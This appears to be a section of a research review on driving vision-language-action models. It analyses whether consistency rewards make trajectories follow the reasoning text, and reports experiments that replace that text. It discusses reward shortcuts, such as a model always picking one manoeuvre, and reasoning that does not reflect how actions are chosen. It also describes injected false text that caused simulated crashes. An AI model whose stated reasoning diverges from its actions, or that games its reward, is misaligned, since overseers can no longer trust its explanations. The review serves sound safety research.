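### Three ways to earn the reward

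If a model writes "stop" at a red light but plans to drive on, training could raise the consistency reward to 1 in three ways. It could change the text to fit the trajectory, so that the model writes "drive on", or change the trajectory to fit the text, so that the car stops. It could also improve the model's recognition of red lights, so that both text and trajectory fit what the expert driver did.

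More generally, the expected reward in a scene X is

E[r] = Σ_{T,A} p(T, A | X) · r(T, A)

The consistency reward depends only on how often each text T occurs with each trajectory A. Two models with the same joint probabilities receive the same reward, even if their internal mechanisms differ. The shared-cause and mediated models in the 100-scene example would both receive the maximum reward, so a high reward cannot be used to identify the cause of the agreement.

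Better driving doesn't show that the trajectory depends on the text either. Suppose there are two possible manoeuvres, and the text and trajectory each get the right one 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and both are right in 0.64/0.68 = 94% of those. Rewarding agreement therefore mostly rewards correct outputs, even if the trajectory never uses the text. This could be why Alpamayo-R1's ADE fell when Wang and colleagues added the consistency reward. Alternatively, the reasoning reward may have brought the text closer to the recorded decision, while the consistency reward brought the trajectory closer to the text.

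### Why the reward may still strengthen dependence

In practice, GRPO samples several outputs for each scene, and these can differ. Let p be the probability that the text says "stop" and q the probability that the trajectory stops. In a shared-cause model that samples the two independently,

agreement = p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

In an ambiguous scene with p = q = 0.5, agreement is only 50%. A model whose trajectory follows its text reaches 100%, because the trajectory changes whenever the text does.

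GRPO also trains each token in the context of the tokens before it. Suppose that, in the same scene, "stop" followed by a stopping trajectory and "drive on" followed by driving on both score well. Training then makes each trajectory more likely after the matching words. A network can learn both only if its trajectory tokens depend on the text. This is a reason to expect that a consistency reward makes actions depend more on the reasoning.

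The model can also reach 100% agreement by always choosing the same manoeuvre in a given scene, since the trajectory then doesn't have to depend on the text. The KL penalty discourages this if the earlier model's choices varied, but in clear scenes they may have varied little. If 80 of 100 scenes are clear and 20 are evenly ambiguous, a shared-cause model already has 90% agreement, so using the text could add only ten points. Training would also rarely include text that plainly contradicts the images, so the model may never learn how to respond to it.

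In Alpamayo-R1, this training acts on the trajectory tokens rather than on the separate decoder that plans the car's path. Alpamayo 1.5, which went through RL, responds more strongly than the released R1 when researchers replace its text, but the two releases also differ in other ways.

### Consistency rewards in other models

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) justifies penalising mismatches even when the driving is good, on the grounds that a correct action with inconsistent reasoning may be correct only by accident. Developers have since applied this idea to different parts of the output.

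In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to drive through roadworks. The model writes its reasoning, then one of five steering meta-actions, then a path of 15 points in the camera image. Software classifies the path by its average curvature. The reward is 1 if this class matches the stated meta-action, 0.5 if the direction matches but the sharpness of the turn differs, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a check of the output format, this was the only reward.

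Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%. The average error fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, and the share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 11.5% to 7.0% across the 2,032 test samples. The error over the first ten points rose slightly, from 3.52 to 3.64 pixels, so the improvement in average error came from later points in the path.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that agreement can substitute for explicit trajectory supervision when the reasoning is grounded in what the cameras show. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning or the trajectory is correct. A model that always wrote "go straight" and planned a straight path would get the maximum reward, and training had no KL penalty to discourage this. The lower error suggests that this did not happen, probably because training started from a competent model and lasted only one pass through the data. The reward also doesn't account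 for speed, so a model can write "slow down" and then plan a path that speeds up without penalty.

WorkDrive rewards a match between the meta-action and the trajectory, so the prose before the meta-action doesn't affect its reward either. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a reward by Yang and colleagues that uses rules to compare fields in the structured reasoning with the final meta-action. A model could satisfy either reward and still have a mismatch in the step that the reward doesn't check. Alpamayo-R1's reward compares the text directly with the trajectory, but checks only the stated manoeuvre, not the reason for it.

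*STEER* (2026) gives outputs that include reasoning a consistency reward of 0 or 1. To teach the model when to reason, its training also compares results with and without reasoning in the same scene. This comparison shows whether reasoning helps, but the benefit could come from the presence of the text rather than its content.

*CausalDriveBench* names the consistency reward as a probable cause of Alpamayo 1.5's poor answers to questions about cause and effect.

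### A critic for the whole chain of reasoning

Foutter and colleagues argue that matching the action to the text is necessary but not sufficient. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model writes that it will change lanes because the next lane is clear and the line is dashed. This reasoning is functional if it leads to a better path. For it to be faithful, the stated reasons must determine the manoeuvre, so the car should continue straight without the tree there.

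The researchers first examined whether RL improves reasoning and driving together, using 200 samples from Alpamayo models before and after RL. An annotator judged whether the two models' reasoning differed substantively and whether each model's reasoning fitted the scene. Separately, they recorded which model had the lower error along the road and to the side.

The sideways error improved most reliably when the RL model's text was better, but it also improved when both texts were equally ungrounded and when the earlier model's text was better. The earlier model did better overall only when the text had changed and neither version fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning quality and driving inconclusive. RL can evidently improve a trajectory without improving the text, but text of unchanged quality could still influence the trajectory, so this comparison does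 not measure how much the trajectory depends on the text.

They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check the five links between scene, justification, meta-action and trajectory. Its training data contained 40,000 examples. A quarter came from annotated expert drives and a quarter from a driving model's own outputs. In the rest, the researchers had swapped or rewritten one part. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent, and its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio had a balanced accuracy of 87%.

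The reward during RL was

r = −ADE + Σ_e log P_e + r_format

P_e is the critic's probability that link e is consistent, and r_format is +1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise. The sum of logarithms is −0.53 if all five probabilities are 0.9, but −4.65 if four are 0.99 and one is 0.01. A single clear contradiction therefore lowers the reward about as much as four metres of extra error.

Foutter and colleagues compared this reward with others, starting RL from the same supervised model each time. They ran RL on scenes in the United States, and the results below are for about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

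| Reward | ADE | All links consistent | Trajectory matches meta-action | Trajectory matches justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Grade against expert example | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio and accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs, but its error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward. Rewarding accuracy alone had already raised agreement between trajectory and meta-action by 13.5 percentage points. Grading outputs against an expert example raised it further. The grade used Alpamayo-R1's 0-to-5 scale, but here the judge compared the trajectory as well as the text with the expert example. Both results show that agreement can rise as a model comes closer to the expert's driving.

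Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels, and Gemini also judged the final outputs, so part of Pinocchio's lead may come from matching Gemini's particular judgements. Its lead over the expert-example grade was 3.9 percentage points in Germany and 2.4 in the United States.

Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards, such as fires and fallen cyclists, into 66 camera images. They counted how often a model recognised the hazard and changed its trajectory in a way that fitted both the hazard and its reasoning. The Pinocchio model succeeded in five cases (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%), so the 1.6-fold improvement they report is a difference of two cases. Because the edits changed the image, which influences both the text and the trajectory, each could have responded to the hazard separately.

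### Rewarding a response to different text

A reward could target dependence directly. Training software would replace the model's text T with a text t′ that gives a different manoeuvre, keep the images and ego history fixed, and have the model plan a new trajectory A′. With m(·) for the manoeuvre in a text or trajectory,

r_dep = 1 if m(A′) = m(t′), and 0 otherwise

In the 100-scene example, this reward would be zero for the shared-cause model and at its maximum for the mediated model. A consistency reward cannot distinguish the two models.

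Foutter and colleagues tried something close to it in one of their comparison models, ADE-Swap. They kept the model's trajectory A and measured how much less likely it became after text from other examples with different meta-actions:

r_swap = tanh( 10 · [ p(A | X, T) − (1/5) · Σ_k p(A | X, T_k) ] )

T_1 to T_5 are the substituted texts, and p is the geometric mean of the waypoint probabilities. If p is 0.6 after the model's own text and 0.5 after the substituted texts, the reward is tanh(1), or about 0.76. If the text doesn't affect p, the reward is zero.

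The resulting model scored almost the same as the one trained for accuracy. Its ADE was 4.20 metres, compared with 4.17, and all links were consistent in 43.9% of its outputs, compared with 43.4%. (The formula contains no accuracy term, but the low error and the name suggest that training included one.) Neither result measures how much the trajectory depends on the text, so that dependence may have increased without showing in these figures.

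The reward also has weaknesses that could explain the small effect. The model computes each waypoint's probability given the earlier waypoints of the original trajectory, which reveal the manoeuvre. The substituted texts come from other scenes and may mention objects that are not in the images, so the probability could fall because the text does not match the scene rather than because of the manoeuvre it describes. The reward only requires the original trajectory to become less likely, whereas r_dep requires the new trajectory to carry out the substituted manoeuvre.

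Another comparison model, ADE-Reason, was rewarded when its reasoning text made its trajectory more likely. A presence effect is enough to earn this reward. Only 25.0% of ADE-Reason's outputs were fully consistent, a smaller share than before RL.

In the Stanford student project *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, Yunshan Wang, one of Foutter's co-authors, instead rewarded text for reducing the trajectory's error compared with planning without text. On held-out American scenes, the average error was 6.10 metres with this reward and 6.08 with a plain accuracy reward, a difference well within the margin of error. Two further rewards, based on the probability of the recorded trajectory, did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

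Yunshan Wang acknowledges that the project was not a fair test of the idea. Training was so short that the model barely changed, and both probability rewards had design faults. The rewards also had little to strengthen, because reasoning made almost no difference to the starting model's average error. In the 336 scenes where that model produced complete trajectories both with and without reasoning, the average errors were 6.840 and 6.841 metres respectively. The model had been trained to name manoeuvres in its reasoning, which was short and made up only about 5% of its context.

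If a reward like r_dep did work, it could teach the model to follow false text. For example, if the substituted text were "the road is clear, keep speed" while a pedestrian was on the crossing, the model would earn the reward by driving on. Models also write unsafe text themselves, as Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes did in DriveAlignBench, and a model that always followed its text would act on it.

Developers could reduce this risk by substituting only texts that give another safe manoeuvre, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. The model would then learn to follow its text when more than one manoeuvre is safe, and the accuracy and safety rewards could still teach it to brake for the pedestrian. Its actions would no longer be fully mediated by the text, since the images could override it. SimLingo's prompt indicates whether to refuse unsafe instructions, but a model that reads its own text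 would have to detect false text from the images without any warning.

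## What happens to the trajectory when the reasoning text is replaced

An experimenter can test whether a trajectory depends on the reasoning text by running a trained model twice on the same scene and changing only the text. Three 2026 studies did this with Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues describe the link between text and trajectory as weak, Nguyen and colleagues describe it as strong, and *CausalDriveBench* found no link.

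To check that inserting text did not in itself disturb the models, Nguyen and colleagues reinserted each model's own text. Alpamayo's trajectories came out identical, and ORION's differed by less than 2 millimetres. Manalu and colleagues also measured the response to a paraphrase and subtracted it:

Δ = D(edited, own) − D(paraphrase, own)

D is the average displacement error (ADE) between the trajectory decoded from the changed text and the one decoded from the model's own text. Δ is D for an edit that changes the meaning minus D for a paraphrase. For example, if replacing "slow down" with "keep speed" moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres, and replacing it with the paraphrase "reduce speed" moves it by 0.3 metres, then Δ is 0.6 metres. A negative Δ means that the paraphrase moved the trajectory more than the edit did.

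They made five edits:

- Deletion removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- A rewrite by a language model changes the manoeuvre, for example from "nudge left" around a truck to "nudge right".
- A negation uses a fixed template, for example that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.
- A transplant uses a decision sentence from another scene.

The table gives the average Δ in metres. The last column gives the ADE from blanking the cameras, as a reference for each model. DriveLM here means 799 city scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV means 349 events from NVIDIA's open driving dataset.

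| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Rewrite | Negation | Transplant | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
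| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

### When the presence of text matters more than its meaning

In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler moved the trajectory by an average of 15.65% of the camera-blanking effect, while the three edits that changed its meaning moved it by 3.26%. Both models therefore show mainly a presence effect, although meaning had some influence in AutoVLA, where the rewrite reached 8% of the camera-blanking effect on DriveLM and 10% on PhysicalAI-AV.

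The edits replaced more of the reasoning text in some models than in others. In Alpamayo, they replaced the whole text, which is a single sentence. In AutoVLA, they replaced only the part that gives the action and its reason, and in ORION, only the justification that follows the recommended action. The unedited text in AutoVLA and ORION could still point to the original manoeuvre, so a small change in trajectory in those models doesn't by itself show that the text's meaning has no effect.

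The evidence on ORION is stronger because Nguyen and colleagues replaced all three of its answers, including the recommended action. They tested it in CARLA, the simulator it was trained on. ORION's text and action agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle, so it looked like the more faithful model judged by agreement alone. The researchers then inserted different texts as ORION drove along an empty city street and measured how far ahead it planned to be after three seconds.

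| Text given to ORION | Average change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| One of its own texts, from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 m |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |
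| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.17 m |

Shuffling the words made no difference, and repeating one word found in all of ORION's texts on this street had a larger effect than a real text. The text from the moment of braking recommends keeping speed. Texts about a pedestrian or a red light made ORION plan to go further. When it drove with the pedestrian text inserted at every step, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second.

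ORION's trajectory therefore changes with the length and wording of the reasoning text, not with its meaning. The high agreement between its reasoning and trajectory must come mostly from a shared cause.

### Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, all three changes to the text's meaning shifted the model's trajectory, by 14.5% to 19.5% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text shifted it barely more than paraphrasing did. The model can apparently produce its usual trajectory without any text, but text that describes a different manoeuvre can still change that trajectory.

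An average of 0.64 metres for the rewrite could mean a slight change in every scene or a large change in a few. If a rewrite turned steady driving into a full stop in four scenes out of 100 (an ADE of about 16.5 metres in each) and had no effect in the rest, the average would be 0.66 metres. ADE also doesn't measure direction, so it can't show whether the car moved as the new text instructed.

Nguyen and colleagues did measure whether the planned distance became shorter or longer. On the same empty street, text about a stationary car in the lane shortened Alpamayo 1.5's planned distance two seconds ahead by 0.39 metres on average. Text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear lengthened it by 0.08 metres. On a suburban route, the same three texts changed it by −0.33, −0.33 and +0.23 metres. All six changes were in the direction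 the text implied.

The effect grew when the car carried out each plan and the researchers kept inserting the same text. After 5.9 seconds, the text about a nonexistent car had cut the distance travelled by 20.1 metres (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0). A car at the simulation's top speed of 8.5 metres per second covers about 50 metres in that time. The pedestrian text cut the distance by 14.9 metres, while the text about a clear road made no measurable difference.

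A plan that puts the car 0.39 metres further back after two seconds implies a deceleration of about 0.2 metres per second squared. Held for 5.9 seconds, that deceleration would put the car only 3.4 metres further back. The ego history probably explains much of the gap. Once the car has slowed a little, its history shows it slowing, so both the text and the history make braking more likely. The open-loop average may also include moments when the car was already too slow to brake much.

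Alpamayo 1.5's own text could have the same effect. On the suburban route, the model generated text about nonexistent speed bumps and animals, got stuck, and did not finish any of the four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The images still came from the same simulated road, so the false text must have helped keep the car from moving.

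Alpamayo 1.5 still scored lower than ORION on agreement. When it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane, its text and action agreed only 13% of the time. The model brakes early and is soon moving so slowly that it can barely slow further, but its text still says to slow down.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited texts with their trajectories. For texts that commit to a movement left or right, they checked whether the trajectory ended on that side of the car's initial heading. AutoVLA's trajectory did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

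Bends in the road distort this measure and any other comparison based on the initial heading. Even a bend with a radius of 4 kilometres, which a driver would barely notice, moves the endpoint of a 64-metre plan by half a metre, about as much as a small nudge within a lane. *Drive the Thoughts* found that Alpamayo 1.5 rarely or never writes about nudges that leave the lane, so many of the nudges it mentions should be about this small.

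Suppose that bends in the road shift the trajectory's endpoint by anything from 10 metres left to 10 metres right, with every value equally likely, and that the car always moves an extra half metre in the stated direction. The trajectory would then end on the stated side in only 52.5% of scenes, so a model could always adjust in the stated direction and still score barely above chance on this test.

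The measure works better for AutoVLA because its sideways movements are larger. The median endpoints of its "left" and "right" trajectories on DriveLM are 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many are turns. For Alpamayo 1.5, the gap is 0.01 metres. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which can determine both the stated direction and the turn, so the two can often agree even though editing the text has little effect on the trajectory.

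Alpamayo 1.5's true mismatch rate is probably well below the 54% this test implies. In *Drive the Thoughts*, people who could consider the lane found mismatches in 26 of 100 reliable texts, though that sample covers all kinds of manoeuvre.

Manalu and colleagues also erased an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections. The model then wrote new text and planned again. They did this for 157 objects mentioned by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. In the new texts, the models never treated the erased object as still present, so this part of the reasoning depended on the images.

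The trajectory did not always change when the text did. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed from "nudge right" for a truck to "nudge left" for another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Even if the text and trajectory had always changed together, the edited image could have caused both changes.

### CausalDriveBench

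*CausalDriveBench* tests whether driving models understand which objects in a scene influence the car. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked by the road. The light is a cause of the car's movement, the pedestrian would become one by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences, based on 850 recorded scenes from nuScenes.

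Guessing would get 45.8% of the answers right. The best of the 13 models, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason2, got 70.6%. ORION got 57.3%, and Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on Cosmos-Reason2, got 36.9%.

In 1,000 further tasks, the prompt describes a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and asks for a new trajectory, but the images stay the same. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8% of cases and hardly changed in 34.0%. ORION's trajectory hardly changed in 98.7% of cases.

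Across the 13 models, accuracy on questions about causes was almost unrelated to trajectory error in the original scenes, with a correlation of −0.1. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that language and motor planning are "statistically decoupled". But the correlation compares models with each other, so it can't show whether any one model uses its own text. A model could answer the questions badly and still brake whenever it writes "slow down".

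The paper also examines why some models lost more accuracy than others during training for driving. It compares three RL-post-trained models with general-purpose models of the same family.

| Model | What RL rewarded | Change in accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning quality, consistency with the trajectory, and driving | −33.7 points |
| RecogDrive | Driving only, with the language model frozen | −8.7 points |
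| OpenREAD | Correct answers and, separately, driving | −2.3 points |

They suggest that the consistency reward caused the damage by penalising any reasoning that did not fit ordinary driving. In the main text they state that reward design explains the differences between the models, but in an appendix they call this a hypothesis and note that nobody retrained a model with a different reward. The three models also differ in their training data and base models. UniDrive-VLA, which has the same base model as OpenREAD, lost 11.2 points. The main text attributes the gap between UniDrive-VLA and OpenREAD entirely to their rewards, but the appendix does not list UniDrive-VLA among the models trained with RL.

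Another appendix reports that, for three of the four kinds of question, activity in the last ten layers of Alpamayo 1.5's language model varied along only 1.4 to 3.7 independent directions on average, compared with 43 to 58 in Cosmos-Reason-2. Those layers also hardly changed the prediction of the next word. This behavior might help explain the poor answers, but it would not prevent the reasoning from reaching the trajectory decoder. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes, each layer of the decoder takes input from the matching layer of the language model, so the decoder can still use the middle layers.

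In a single scene, where the car accelerates through a green light, the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives: caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's five trajectories lay on top of one another, even when the researchers also hid the images and the ego history, which left the text as the only information about the scene. OpenREAD's trajectories spread out once the researchers hid its images.

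*CausalDriveBench* infers that current driving models produce language "in parallel with, rather than upstream of" the trajectory. Alpamayo is built differently, since its decoder takes the reasoning as input.

The way the researchers ran the model may explain the result. In the benchmark's published prompts, they ask Alpamayo 1.5 to write its waypoints as text. If they did the same in this test, the language model produced the trajectories and the decoder played no part. The model also received unfamiliar inputs: 1.5 seconds of images from front, side and rear cameras. NVIDIA trained it mainly on 0.4 seconds of images from four forward and side cameras, and tested it only in that setting. The researchers also report no check that the inserted text reached the computation of the trajectory. Such a check matters because even completely opposite texts had no effect when no other input was available.

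### Reconciling the three results

| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | *CausalDriveBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Real drives | CARLA simulator | Real drives |
| Scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 | 349 events | Two empty routes, plus trials with obstacles | One |
| New text | Altered or transplanted decisions | Invented obstacles or a clear road | Five invented situations |
| Control | Paraphrase | The model's own text | Unedited run |
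| Yardstick | Percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras | Planned distance, distance driven and crashes | Visible spread of plotted trajectories |
| Result | 14.5–19.5% | 20.1 m less travelled after 5.9 s | No effect |

The "weak" open-loop effect that Manalu and colleagues found and the "strong" one that Nguyen and colleagues found differ by a factor of only about two. If the deceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared continued for a 6.4-second plan, the car would end 4.0 metres further back, with an ADE of 1.3 metres. The rewrites on real images produced a difference of 2.1 metres at the endpoint and an ADE of 0.64 metres, after subtracting the change caused by paraphrasing.

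Nguyen and colleagues expect their figures to be too high. Alpamayo was trained on real images, and unfamiliar simulated images probably make it depend more on the text.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the effect is measured. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and every obstacle at once, so the effect of editing one decision will usually look small by comparison. Nguyen and colleagues divided the average change by its typical variation, which gave about −1.0 for the text about a stationary car. By convention that is a large effect, but the measure depends on how consistent the change is as well as its size, so a trajectory that was consistently just 10 centimetres shorter could score just as high.

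A modest effect on speed could also be hard to see in *CausalDriveBench*'s plots. Over three seconds, the same deceleration would shorten a straight path by 0.9 metres, and the slower path would lie on top of the faster one. This overlap can't explain the results for left and right turns, which should have bent the path. The evidence from hundreds of events and repeated simulated drives outweighs a null result from one scene. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory depends on the meaning of its text, but only partly.

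### How much of the change from R1 is due to RL

Both larger studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to replaced text than the released Alpamayo-R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues describe R1's effects as three to five times weaker, but their own figures vary more than that. On the empty street, R1's response was weaker than Alpamayo 1.5's by a factor of 1.6 for the text about a clear road, 5.9 for the stationary car and 8 for the pedestrian.

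The results from Manalu and colleagues also vary with the edit. R1's response to the rewrite was three quarters the size of Alpamayo 1.5's, but its response was only about a sixth the size for the negation and about a seventh for the transplant. R1 therefore depended on the meaning of some texts even without RL.

R1 may use text mainly when it fits the images, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 also responds to text that doesn't. This difference would fit the results of both studies, because the rewrites can keep objects that are in the scene, such as the truck in the example above, while transplants and invented obstacles often mention things that the images don't show.

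RL may have caused this, but other changes between the releases could also explain it. NVIDIA's announcement of Alpamayo 1.5, *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), lists a new ability to plan from commands such as "turn left in 200m". A model that learned to follow such commands could also follow text that it writes itself.

The number of reasoning examples may be the same for both models. NVIDIA's August 2026 summary lists 3 million for each, whereas R1's original model card lists 700,000 for R1. If the later figure is right, the number of examples doesn't explain the stronger response.

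NVIDIA has released RL training scripts for Alpamayo 1, so outside researchers could help settle the question. They could train two copies of the R1 weights with RL, one with a consistency reward and one without, and repeat the text replacements on both copies and the original. Until someone does this, the stronger response can't be credited to RL alone.

### Faithful text and wrong text

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether false text could cause an accident by placing an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserting text telling Alpamayo 1.5 to accelerate because the road was clear. Without that text, the car stopped in every trial.

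| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how prominent the obstacle is in the images. In their view, a stopped car fills enough of the view to outweigh the text, while a pedestrian does not. The difference between pedestrians and the car is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reduction of one crash in the centre of the lane could easily be. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the obstacle's size, distance and contrast separately, so the point at which the images override the text is unknown. That point may also differ with real images.

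They describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the text affects the trajectory, an engineer can use it to learn why the car acted as it did, but mistakes in the text can also reach the controls. Without that effect, the mistakes are harmless, but the text doesn't explain the car's actions.

ORION's text doesn't explain its actions, and the meaning of the text has little influence on the trajectory. But changing the text's length can shorten the planned path by several metres, and a false report of a pedestrian even made the model drive faster.

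Nguyen and colleagues propose detecting false text before it reaches the trajectory decoder, or limiting its influence on decisions that affect safety. One limit would be to let the text add caution but never remove it. For example, "stop for the pedestrian" could make the car brake, but "the road is clear" could not cancel braking based on the images. The text would still affect the trajectory in many of the cases that engineers most want to understand.

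Such a rule would have prevented the crashes with pedestrians but not the false stops. Alpamayo 1.5 would still have got stuck on the suburban route because of animals that existed only in its reasoning text, and a car that brakes unnecessarily on a busy road can be hit from behind.
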